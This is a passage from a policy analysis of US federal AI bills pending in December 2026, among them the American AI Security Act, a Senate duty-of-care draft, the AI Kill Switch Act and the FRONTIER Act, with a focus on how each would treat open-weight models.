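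Foreign customers may therefore respond to harsher controls on closed models by moving to open ones, but usage figures don't settle whether they have. Chinese developers accounted for more than 45% of weekly tokens on OpenRouter by April 2026, according to the Manhattan Institute, and the National Law Review put the Chinese share at about 61% in mid-2026. The share had been rising since late 2024, when it was 1.2%, long before the June order, so lower prices and better models probably explain most of the growth.

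### The federal bills in December 2026

The bills differ most in how they choose which models to cover.

| Bill | What it would do | How its scope treats open weights | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Require an NSA review before release | "Covered foundation models", with no reported exemption for open ones | Introduced 10 November; in two House committees |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Require developers to design against catastrophic risks; let the government block releases | Models with the most advanced capabilities, which may leave out open models that trail | No published text in mid-September |
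| Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152 | Promote American open models and assess the risks of foreign adversaries' models | Supports "qualified open models" from US persons; excludes those from countries such as China | Passed a House subcommittee on 1 September |
| CHINA FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670 | Ban models from government devices and purchases | Only open-weight models from Chinese developers | Introduced 1 October; in a House committee |

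Only the American AI Security Act and the Senate draft would put safety duties on developers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating the draft with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough to qualify. If the final bill covered only those companies, it would bind the leading closed developers but not Meta's open models or the Chinese ones, and a residual penalty arises in that situation. The negotiators also disagreed over who would run the tests.

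The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would address risk by publishing information. Its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), says the Commerce Department would have to assess foreign adversaries' models for weak safeguards, threats to Americans' data, censorship and possible help with weapons, and compare the models' cost and performance with those of American open models. Buyers could use the results, but no developer would have to change a model.

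Two other House bills could affect open weights through their wording. Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. No developer can do that to a downloaded copy. Unless the bill exempts copies outside the developer's control, as California's vetoed SB 1047 did, it would in effect forbid covered developers to publish weights.

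The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would require frontier developers to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent reviews (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill reserves a fuller assessment of safety frameworks for "very large" frontier developers and defines AI development spending (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act*). If that definition helps decide who counts as very large, a company that distilled a capable model cheaply could avoid the assessment.

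In September, Representative Jay Obernolte, who wrote the original draft of the FRONTIER Act with Representative Lori Trahan, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Democrats have since won majorities in both chambers, starting in January, and Lau and colleagues report that it is unclear what the new Congress will do on AI. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Stricter chip export controls have a better chance than the other measures of becoming law before then, because members of both parties are trying to add them to the year-end defence bill.
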